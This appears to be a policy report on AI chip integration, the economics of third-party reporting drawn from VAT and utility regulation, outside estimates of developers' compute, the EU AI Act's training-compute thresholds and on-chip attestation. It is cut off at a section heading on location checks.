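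*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that a newcomer could build an accelerator comparable to Nvidia's Rubin for $42,000 to $50,000, which is 20–35% less than the market price of $58,000 to $78,000. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's gross margin, which implies that Nvidia spends only about $15,000 to $20,000 to make a chip that sells at that price. Matsuoka includes design costs, which gross margin leaves out, and assumes that a small buyer pays more for memory. But design costs of several hundred million dollars, spread over 100,000 chips, add only a few thousand dollars per chip, so a large developer may well save more than Matsuoka estimates.

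A chip that is cheaper to buy can still cost more to use. Matsuoka measures inference cost by the cost of moving data between memory and processor, and expects first-generation custom chips to use less of their memory's speed because their software is immature. If all goes well, such a chip costs about $0.072 per petabyte moved. The expected figure is $0.082, roughly the same as for bought chips, and a late chip or one with poor software costs $0.105 or more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, goes further, arguing that competitors' chips would be too expensive even if they were free. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains that a data centre has a fixed supply of power, so a chip that produces less per watt costs its owner lost output. This argument holds for inefficient chips, but Jalapeño produces at least as much per watt as Rubin.

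AI developers can gain from having an alternative to Nvidia without replacing it. *Make and Buy* (Loertscher and Riordan, 2019) models an integrated customer that can produce internally when outside suppliers charge too much, and buy otherwise. Independent suppliers are then less sure of a sale, so they invest less in cutting their costs. This drawback is more likely to outweigh the savings when many suppliers compete. AI chips have few suppliers, which favours integration, and Google and OpenAI both make and buy chips.

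### Supply and performance

Apart from price, buying is difficult because demand for AI computing often exceeds supply, according to the OECD. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) examined the relationships among 25 companies in the AI supply chain and tentatively concluded that one of the main reasons for their alliances was access to enough computing for large training runs. Most of these alliances were partnerships with cloud companies, because OpenAI had not yet begun its chip programme in earnest.

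A developer that designs its own chip no longer has to wait for Nvidia's deliveries, but it still has to wait for memory, which Matsuoka expects small buyers to receive later than large ones. This could help explain OpenAI's letters of intent with the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the size of its commitment to Broadcom.

The clearest reason in Anthropic's plans is performance, since the company wants to design its chip and its future models together. Much of the knowledge this requires is hard to write into a specification or a licence. *Innovation and the Firm* (Lee, 2018) argues that the need to combine such unwritten knowledge helps explain why integration is common in industries that rely on patents, even though patents should make it easier for firms to trade technology. Jalapeño's fast movement of data, which suits inference, is consistent with this motive, but it doesn't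 prove that OpenAI itself had to design the chip, since a chip company with the same information might have made the same choice.

### Keeping plans from competitors

A chip company knows how many chips a developer ordered and when, and a co-design partner may learn what the developer's next model will look like. If the supplier also serves the developer's competitors, or is one, the developer may prefer to design its own chips to protect this information. Barrera and Waldman discuss this motive in an unpublished 2019 paper, *Vertical Integration, Secrecy, and High Tech Industries*. Aguirre cites the paper to support the view that integrated firms can avoid sharing sensitive data, and lists secrecy among the likely causes of integration in AI, but calls for more testing.

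So far, in-house chip design has given developers only limited secrecy, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all use Broadcom and TSMC. OpenAI has therefore exchanged one shared supplier, Nvidia, for others, and Broadcom probably knows more about OpenAI's future needs than a seller of standard GPUs would. Secrecy explains the decisions to design the core in-house and not to depend entirely on Google's chips better than it explains the programme as a whole.

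Contracts can protect secrets too. *Supply Chain Contracts That Prevent Information Leakage* (Chen and Özer, 2019) identifies types of contract that let competing retailers share information with a common supplier without it reaching their rivals. But these retailers are ordering stock, not revealing the design of a future product, which is harder to protect.

### Escaping oversight

Hiding something from a competitor is a different aim from hiding it from a government, though the same arrangement may serve both. Coase noticed that governments often treat a sale differently from the same transfer inside a firm. A sales tax applies only to the sale, and quotas and price controls may not apply to a firm that produces for its own use. He wrote that such rules encourage firms to grow, but he found it hard to believe that they had brought firms into existence. A duty to report chip sales would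 likewise apply only to sales, so it could in principle give developers a reason to make chips instead of buying them.

The history of the American programmes gives little support to the idea that companies design their own chips to avoid oversight. Google was running TPUs in its data centres by 2015, long before governments proposed to track AI chips. Microsoft announced Maia 100 within weeks of President Biden's reporting order, far too soon for the order to have prompted it. The order's thresholds also counted operations on any chip, so an in-house design gave no exemption. OpenAI continued with Jalapeño after President Trump revoked the order. Google also sells its chips to a competitor, and OpenAI presented its own at an industry conference, which companies trying to hide their computing power would not usually do.

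The sums involved also suggest that developers integrate to save money rather than to avoid reporting requirements. A 20% saving on 100,000 accelerators at $58,000 each is worth about $1.2 billion, and filing a report costs very little by comparison. The suspicion is more plausible if developers fear what a government might do with the report, such as delaying a model, which could cost them far more than filing. No company would advertise that motive, so the absence of public statements is weak evidence against it.

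The best evidence that developers make their own chips partly to avoid oversight would be internal documents that list weaker reporting duties among the benefits of a chip programme. Researchers could also look for developers that switched to slower or more expensive in-house chips soon after a government began to monitor purchases, while developers elsewhere kept buying chips. Lobbying to exempt in-house chips from a reporting rule would also suggest this motive. Aguirre notes that there is fairly good evidence that integrated firms find it easier to avoid tax, but less evidence about disclosure rules.

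Government action has affected integration in other ways. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm, which licenses processor designs, in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission challenged it. American export restrictions made Nvidia's chips scarce in China, and the Chinese government responded with programmes to make the country more self-sufficient in semiconductors. By mid-2026 Huawei-designed processors with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory were running LineShine, the supercomputer in Shenzhen that took first place in the TOP500 ranking. Matsuoka, however, judges it a few years behind on measures relevant to AI. Chinese companies that design their own chips escape some American oversight, but the loss of access to foreign chips is reason enough for them to design their own.

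Rules that apply only to chip purchases could have more influence in future on whether developers design their own chips. If Matsuoka is right that an average newcomer's own chip costs about as much to use as a bought one, a modest burden on buying could be enough to make a newcomer design its own. A rule that covered bought, rented and in-house chips equally would not have this effect.

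## What regulators learn when buyer and seller are separate firms

When Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a model developer, both companies record the sale. If the developer later tells a regulator that it bought 6,000, the regulator can check that figure with Nvidia. When a company moves 10,000 chips from its own chip division to its own data centres, the only full record of the transfer belongs to the company the regulator is trying to check. The main worry about integration is that regulators lose the separate seller's record.

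In third-party reporting, the authorities get information about a firm from someone it trades with. Most of the research on it concerns tax. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites an official American study which found that the evasion rate for personal income was 56% where third parties reported little or nothing, and under 5% where they reported a lot. The gap is so large that reporting very likely explains a good part of it, but probably not all. Much of the income that third parties don't report goes to small family businesses, which can take payment in cash, while employers often deduct the tax on wages before paying them.

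### How value-added tax sets buyers against sellers

Value-added tax (VAT) is a good example of two firms' records checking each other. Each firm owes tax on its sales but can deduct the tax it paid on its purchases if it has invoices for them. Suppose the rate is 19%, as in Chile. A supplier with no purchases of its own sells goods to a shop for 100, and the shop sells them to customers for 150.

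| What the firms report | Supplier pays | Shop pays | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 19.0 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Supplier reports a sale of 60, shop reports a purchase of 100 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 20.9 |
| Both report 60 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
| Both report 60, and the shop hides 40 of its sales to customers | 11.4 | 9.5 | 20.9 |

If the supplier lies alone, it saves 7.6, but an auditor who compares the two firms' books will find a mismatch. If the shop joins in, it loses exactly what the supplier gains. The two can profit together only if the shop also hides some of its sales to customers, who can't deduct the tax and so have no reason to ask for a receipt. Collusion therefore has to start with retail sales and work back up the chain.

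If a single firm made the goods and sold them to customers, it would still owe 28.5 in tax, but there would be no intermediate sale of 100 and so no invoice for it. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) suggests that firms may have a reason to integrate at the retail stage because evasion is easier there, though nobody had yet measured how large this effect was.

VAT also affects whom firms trade with. A registered firm can't deduct purchases from an unregistered supplier, and an unregistered firm has no use for an invoice, so each does better trading with its own kind. *Value Added Taxes, Chain Effects and Informality* (de Paula and Scheinkman, 2009) tested this with a survey of about 48,000 very small Brazilian businesses. A business was about 6 percentage points more likely to be registered if the share of registered firms in its client industries was 10 points higher. For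 supplier industries, the figure was just under 4 points.

These are correlations, and firms that trade with each other may be alike for many reasons. More convincing evidence comes from goods such as tyres, for which Brazil collects all the VAT from the manufacturer, based on an estimated retail price. Distributors and garages still buy from one another, but they neither owe VAT nor get a credit for it. In industries taxed this way, the positive link between a firm's registration and its clients' registration disappeared. This suggests that the tax credit creates the link, and that trade between separate firms is not enough.

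### The Chilean experiments

Pomeranz worked with Chile's tax authority on two randomized experiments to test whether this paper trail deters evasion. The first measured how firms reacted to the threat of an audit. Counting detected evasion wouldn't have answered the question, because an audit often can't uncover a retail sale if the shop never issued a receipt.

An audit is more likely to expose a false figure if another firm has a record of the same sale. If firms cheated equally on all their sales, an audit warning should therefore make them correct their reported sales to other firms the most. But if the paper trail had already deterred them from cheating on those sales, they would have little to correct.

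Chile's tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, most of them in December 2008, saying it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. Two smaller groups of about 18,500 firms each received either an appeal to the country's good record of paying tax or a notice about the authority's website. The audit warning raised the median firm's monthly VAT by 7.6% over four months, while the other two letters had no significant effect on the median.

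Pomeranz then looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The warning raised by 1.33 percentage points the share of firms declaring more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Consumer sales leave no second record, so one would expect this difference if the paper trail was already deterring firms from underreporting sales to other firms. The comparison would mislead if firms had read the letter as a warning about retail sales in particular, but interviews before the mailing gave no sign of this.

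The second experiment covered 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that the authority suspected of evasion. The authority told a random half of them that an audit was coming. Because of delays and a large earthquake, auditors reached only 1,527 of the firms, whose books identified 2,829 suppliers and clients. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, compared with suppliers of the other firms. Clients showed no significant change. This is the pattern to expect if a firm facing an audit starts insisting on invoices for its purchases, since its suppliers must then declare those sales.

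However, the suspected firms had been subject to VAT all along, and it hadn't kept them honest. Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit, and small rural firms could reasonably expect that nobody would check theirs. Pomeranz therefore considers the usual description of VAT as "self-enforcing" misleading. Delhi's tax authority, by contrast, systematically compares buyers' and sellers' reports and automatically notifies both firms when the reports don't match (Mittal and Mahajan 2017). Nvidia's sales records, too, can deter a developer from lying only if the developer thinks a regulator might check them.

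### How many people know the truth

A second firm also adds people who know about the deal. Kleven and colleagues built a model in which the number of people who know limits collusion, even when everyone involved would gain from it. Suppose *N* people know the true figures, and each has an independent chance *ε* of revealing them, whether by mistake, after a quarrel or for reasons of conscience. The probability that at least one does so is

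1 − (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>

If the firm is caught, it pays the tax it evaded plus a fine of *θ* times that amount. Hiding one dollar of tax then saves a dollar and has an expected cost of (1 + θ) times the probability of a leak, so cheating pays only as long as

(1 + θ) × [1 − (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>] < 1

For example, if each person who knows about the evasion has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 10% when 10 people know and 63% when 100 do. If the fine is half the evaded tax, evasion loses money on average once 110 people know. This could explain why large firms mostly report wages honestly even though audits are rare and fines modest. In randomized audits of Danish firms, detected evasion also fell steeply as the number of employees rose.

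The result is weaker if a firm can let only a small group know the truth. In a second version of the model, only the people whose own income the firm misreports know about the fraud, and the firm keeps their number below the point where exposure becomes too likely. Kleven and colleagues compare this to illegal corporate tax shelters, which only a few key accountants understand and which save a great deal of money relative to the number of people who know about them.

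Applied to AI, the model makes integration look less worrying than the comparison of one set of records with two does. If a developer hires chip engineers who would otherwise have worked for a vendor, just as many people may know how many chips it has. They may be less willing to talk, because they would be exposing their own employer. If that halved each person's chance of talking, from 1% to 0.5%, it would take 220 people instead of 110 to make cheating unprofitable. A large developer could easily have 220 people who know roughly how many chips it runs. Knowledge of how much computation one training run used would be easier to keep within a small group.

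The model also assumes that the firm is breaking a law. If no rule requires a developer to report its chips, an employee who reveals the number exposes no offence, and the developer faces no fine. If there is such a rule, a government can raise the chance of a leak by paying for information. The American tax authority offers whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in cases worth more than $2 million.

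### Does the argument carry over to chips?

In 2024, Aguirre applied the argument about third-party reporting to AI. Integrated companies can closely control what outsiders learn about them, including how many accelerators they have and the size of their training runs. Aguirre uses Google as an example, since less was publicly known about its TPUs than about Nvidia's GPUs.

That difference exists because Nvidia must report its chip sales to investors as revenue, whereas a TPU that Google installs for itself is one item in its spending on data centres. The gap has probably narrowed, because Google has since begun to sell TPUs and outsiders have learned to estimate how many it has. Nvidia's published revenue also never showed how many chips a particular developer had, so a regulator would need the sales records to find out.

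Aguirre's point about training runs is weaker as an argument against in-house chip design, because a chip vendor usually doesn't know what its customers compute. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own removes an outside record of how many chips it has, but probably not one of its training runs.

Aguirre's evidence that integrated firms find it easier to avoid tax is also indirect. Aguirre cites both Pomeranz and de Paula and Scheinkman. It is reasonable to infer from these studies that a firm with fewer outside transactions has more room to cheat, but neither compared integrated firms with separate ones.

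Aguirre also sees advantages in integration. A company that controls several stages of production can align them and more quickly adopt a common standard, such as a monitor or shutdown mechanism built into its accelerators. Separate firms would first have to agree on the feature, and a vendor might hesitate to add something its customers don't want. Integrated companies may also find it easier to comply with strict privacy and security rules. These advantages help oversight only if the company wants to adopt the standard or has to, and a regulator would still need a way to check a monitor that the developer had designed.

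VAT and chip sales differ most in the buyer's incentives. Under VAT, a shop loses money when its supplier understates a sale, but an AI developer, like a shopper at a store, loses nothing when Nvidia reports too few chips. The developer may even prefer a low figure, to keep its plans from competitors or to stay below a legal threshold. Nvidia wants to keep a large customer and has little reason to volunteer information that might lead to limits on its sales. Both companies keep careful records for their own purposes, but neither gains by sending them to a government.

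Wages are a better precedent, because in Kleven and colleagues' model the employer and the employees would all gain by hiding income together, but the risk that someone will talk and a fine will follow deters them. A law requiring vendors to report large chip sales could work in much the same way. A developer that wanted to hide 4,000 chips would have to persuade its vendor to file a false report and risk a penalty to protect the developer's secret. Without such a law, a developer that buys all its chips from Nvidia may be no more transparent to a government than one that designs its own.

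Governments can also give the buyer a reason to want the seller to report the sale honestly. According to Pomeranz, some countries enter shoppers' receipts in a lottery or let shoppers deduct part of the VAT from their income tax. A tax break for data centres would give developers a similar reason if it applied only to chips that the vendor had reported.

Even honest reports from vendors would leave gaps. When Nvidia sells to a server builder, its invoice may not name the developer. A chip register would therefore need reports from server builders and cloud companies, just as VAT invoices cover each sale along the chain. Developers could also shift their misreporting to something that nobody else records. Kleven and colleagues cite research from Ecuador which found that third-party information can be less effective when taxpayers are able to adjust other, less verifiable figures in their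 returns. Similarly, a developer might report its chip purchases accurately but overstate how many of the chips it uses for inference.

### When the other firm is an affiliate

Some companies trade with each other but have a common owner, which places them between independence and full integration. Utility regulators have dealt with such companies for about a century. A regulator typically lets a utility charge enough to cover its costs, so a group that owns both the utility and its supplier can profit by having the utility overpay. The two companies' books then agree, but the price they record isn't evidence of what the goods were worth.

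In *Smith v. Illinois Bell* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a telephone company that bought most of its equipment from Western Electric, the manufacturing subsidiary of its parent, AT&T. The state regulator argued that the prices were excessive. The Court held that it wasn't enough to show that other manufacturers charged more, and asked for findings on what Western Electric earned from its sales within the group. When the case returned in 1934, the Court explained that it had ordered a closer look because AT&T owned 99% of the telephone company and about the same share of Western Electric. *Western Distributing Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1932) applied the same reasoning to gas, holding that when a local gas company asked to raise its rates, the state could examine the price it paid to an affiliated pipeline.

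A more recent case concerned whether demand existed. Justia's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2021) recounts that Spire planned a gas pipeline near St. Louis and tried to get customers to commit to it in advance, but none did. It then signed a contract with its own affiliate, Spire Missouri, for 87.5% of the capacity and presented this to the federal regulator as evidence that the pipeline was needed. The regulator approved the project, but in June 2021 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval. According to S&P Global, the court found that the regulator had refused to engage seriously with doubts about how much a contract between affiliates could prove. The ruling was narrow. The Allegheny-Blue Ridge Alliance, an advocacy group, quotes a passage in which the judges stressed that demand was flat, that the regulator had not found any cost savings,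 and that there was only one contract.

Regulators of AI may face the same doubt about deals between companies with financial ties, such as Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon owns only part of Anthropic, so their contract is better evidence than contracts between AT&T's subsidiaries were, but a regulator would still have reason to check it against something else. This should be easier for chips than for telephone equipment, because regulators of AI mostly care about quantities rather than prices. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but an outsider may be unable to tell whether two affiliates agreed on the right price.

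Utility regulators could also withhold approval until they had seen the affiliate's figures, because the telephone company needed the state to accept its costs and Spire needed permission for its pipeline. A government that wants to see transfers inside an AI company would need a similar approval to withhold, or a legal right to the records.

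## Estimating a developer's computing power from outside

Researchers, competitors and most regulators can't enter a developer's data centres to count the chips, so they rely on company accounts, analysts' reports, power figures and satellite images. They use these to estimate either the developer's capacity, meaning the chips it can use at a given time, or the computation used to train a particular model. Capacity is easier to estimate, but most legal thresholds apply to training computation.

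### The calculation

The basic formula for a training run is

computation = number of chips × peak rate × share of the peak achieved × time

The peak rate is the most operations per second that a chip can perform on paper. Chips fall well short of it in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose each chip has a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40% of it. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Reaching it would take

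10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds

or about 6.9 million chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 such chips would need 29 days.

One can also start from the model instead of the chips. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

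6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

According to Epoch AI, Meta used 16,000 H100s to train this model. Running at 40% of their peak performance, the chips would have needed about 69 days. Estimating training compute from the size of a model and its training data works equally well for any company's chips, but outsiders can do it only if the developer publishes both figures, and developers of closed models generally don't.

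### How the errors multiply

Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips to within a factor of 2 and the peak rate to within a factor of 1.5. If both guesses are wrong in the same direction, the estimate can be off by a factor of up to 2 × 1.5 = 3. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could then be estimated at anywhere from 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A factor of 3 is the worst case, because independent errors often partly cancel. If each factor describes a 90% range and the errors follow a log-normal distribution, the combined range is

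exp √[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 2.2

in either direction. In practice the outsider also has to guess the share of the peak achieved and the length of the run. If those guesses are good to within factors of 1.3 and 1.5, the 90% range widens to a factor of about 2.6, and the worst case to almost 6.

The peak rate of some chips can be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The number format also matters, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Outsiders often don't know which chip a developer used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models.

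Assuming that a developer used all its chips for one run can cause a larger error than any of these. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 GPUs.

### Evidence for merchant chips

For a merchant chip, an outsider can start from the vendor's accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, probably the best public dataset, does this for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing products each quarter ($102.3 billion in its 2025 financial year) and describes roughly how sales divide between generations of chips. To estimate how many chips were sold, *AI Chip Sales* divides each generation's revenue by an average price pieced together from press reports and analysts. For most chips, its 90% ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 either way, and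 Epoch is most confident in the Nvidia figures.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang later disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is within 3% of Nvidia's, but its Blackwell figure is 15% too low. The Hopper figure is a weaker test of the model because the researchers had raised their assumed prices after the model's Hopper estimate exceeded Nvidia's disclosed figure.

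Nvidia comes closest to naming a developer in its annual report, where it states that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company is almost certainly OpenAI, but Nvidia doesn't give the amount.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. It started from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had disclosed and assumed that the company bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia was selling them. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to lend the first estimate some support.

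The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. That figure implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. The difference may be because Anthropic's chips were cheaper or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

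### Evidence for custom accelerators

Google records no sale for a TPU it keeps, but Broadcom records one because Google buys the chips from it. Broadcom made about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the $20 billion to Google.

To turn this into a number of chips, the researchers need a price, which neither company publishes. They add up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, then allow for Broadcom's profit:

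price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Estimating the number of chips from revenue requires a price per chip, which depends on the assumed profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $2,000 at a 50% margin, so the lower margin implies 25% more chips for the same revenue. For the TPU v7, a training chip that entered production in 2025, this method gives a median price of $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips.

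The mix of chip generations can matter even more. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly Google switches production to new TPUs. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, because it counted more of them as advanced models.

Broadcom doesn't publish a breakdown of its revenue by customer, so its accounts are becoming harder to interpret as it takes on more customers. In 2024 its main customers for custom accelerators were Google and Meta, and Meta had reported what it spent, so outsiders could subtract that to get Google's share. In the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had also started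 shipping OpenAI's chip.

Google's sales of TPUs to other developers make public estimates of who has the chips less certain, though researchers can still track the total number shipped. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has so far assigned every TPU to Google, but it plans to revisit this now that Anthropic is buying them.

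Amazon's computing power is harder to estimate from its partners' accounts, because Marvell and Alchip reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. In January 2026, Epoch AI therefore used satellite images of two large data centres, Amazon's statements about them, and guesses about what share of all Trainium2 chips they held. It estimated 2.5 million chips, but later cut this to Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million. The first estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, outside the usual factor of 1.5.

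Packaging capacity was a better guide in this case. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocation to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Together with the chips from 2024, that fits Amazon's total well. This is one forecast about one chip, so the method may not always be as accurate.

Outside estimates of computing power depend heavily on what chip designers publish, as two Chinese companies show. Cambricon, a publicly traded company that sells accelerators, stated in its annual report that it made 127,673 units in 2025. Huawei publishes no such figure, and estimates of its Ascend production that year range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, which would explain part of the gap.

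### Which developers are hardest to estimate

Judging by Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's computing power is not much harder to estimate than that of developers that use Nvidia's chips. This suggests that in-house chips are not the main obstacle for outsiders.

| Developer | Estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
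| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 | Whether a new group of chips was running yet |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.8 | What its power figure includes, and which chips it had |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | A power figure from a competitor |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Its share of Google's chips |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Its share of Meta's chips |

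The estimate for Meta's lab has the widest range, although it covers only Nvidia and AMD chips. Meta also uses accelerators to choose posts and advertisements, and it doesn't disclose how it divides them between that work and the lab. Google doesn't disclose its split either. The estimate for SpaceX has the narrowest range, even though SpaceX owns most of the chips it uses, because the company has published chip counts and power figures, some of them in the filing for its stock-market listing.

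The high end of the estimated range for Google's total TPUs is 1.5 times the low end, compared with 1.7 times for its Nvidia chips. Outsiders therefore know Google's TPU count at least as well as its Nvidia count, because Broadcom's revenue came mostly from one customer, while Nvidia's comes from many. These ranges suggest that outsiders now know less about how a large company divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses than about TPUs, the gap that concerned Aguirre. The ranges are the researchers' own judgments, though, and the Trainium2 case shows that such judgments can be too confident.

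### The EU's threshold

Under the AI Act, the EU relies on developers to calculate the computation used to train their models, rather than on outside estimates. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do this. Mondaq's *European commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* sets out the two main thresholds. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and that it poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers of models above the higher threshold must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

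A developer that reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, and it must keep records of how it estimated that figure. It can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't present one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The cumulative count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. An outsider who estimated only the main run would undercount. The developer may estimate the total by tracking its hardware use, as in the formula above, or by calculating from the model's architecture. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of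 practice* gives the permitted error as 30% for either method.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines allow it to use a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

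In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical check on the computation that developers report. But the European Commission has had the legal power to inspect models and fine their developers since August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### Whether it matters whose chips the developer uses

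Integration could make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a developer is reporting its computing power honestly. It doesn't make the developer's own count less accurate, because the developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and can measure how fully it used them, whether they are TPUs or GPUs. The rule applies equally to both types of chip.

An outsider doesn't need a precise chip count to conclude that a leading model from one of the largest developers probably exceeds the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, could have performed that many in about four hours. Borderline cases are more likely among smaller developers, which seldom design chips.

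In a close case, an outside estimate is too rough to expose a false report, whoever designed the chips. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and reports 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, far outside the permitted 30% margin of error. If an outsider's central estimate were exactly right but uncertain by a factor of 3, the range would start at 0.67 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the outsider couldn't rule out the false figure. A chip vendor's sales records couldn't settle the matter either, because they don't cover individual training runs. If the developer rents its chips, even ones it designed, the cloud company may have a record of the chip-hours.

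An in-house design gives the developer control over one more number in the formula, the chip's peak rate. Anyone can rent an H100 and measure its speed, but a developer that keeps its chip to itself supplies the peak rate as well as the chip count and hours. Understating the peak rate by a third would lower its reported computation by a third. A regulator could catch this by testing a sample chip, or by asking for the size of the model and its training data and calculating the total from those.

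Outside estimates would matter more for a rule that limited a company's total computing power. If a government had capped Trainium2 fleets at 2 million chips in January 2026, the best public estimate would have put Amazon well over the limit, even though it was well under.

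## Monitoring features built into chips

Outside estimates of a developer's computing power can easily be off by a factor of 1.5 or more. A regulator would have to guess less if each accelerator reported its location and how much it had computed. Policy researchers call features that do this, or that limit what a chip can do, hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some are already in products, mostly to protect data, while others exist only as designs.

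Monitoring features built into chips generally depend on a secret key inside the hardware and on firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. When a chip is sold on the open market, its vendor normally supplies both. With a custom accelerator, the supplier may be the developer that the regulator wants to monitor.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, software or state. The chip signs the statement with a private key that stays inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

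Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes the factory setup of Titan, a small security chip that Google puts in its servers. At the factory that assembles and tests the chips, an automated line carries each Titan into a guarded room with no people in it. The chip generates a random secret and burns it permanently into its own fuses. The equipment in the room never has access to the secret. The chip then derives a public key from the secret, and the equipment signs a record of that key and sends the record to a Google database.

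When a server starts up, its root of trust (the protected part that holds the private key) takes a fingerprint of the startup software. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. A verifier, which is a computer elsewhere on the network, can then check the server as Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* sets out:

1. The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
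2. The root of trust signs this number together with the fingerprints.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the key it expects from that server, and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.

The random number prevents a server from replaying an old answer. Google gives a machine work only if it passes.

A successful check shows that a particular chip was running particular software at a particular moment. It doesn't show what the software does unless the outsider has also examined the code, and it provides no information about chips that were never checked.

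A more ambitious version would prove what work a chip had done. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. A developer could use one to prove, for example, that it had run a certain safety test, without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that this still needs research before regulators could rely on it for AI accelerators. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, but in the sources the paper draws on, the H100's trusted execution environment protected only one at a time. Wider support was planned for later chips.

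### Location checks

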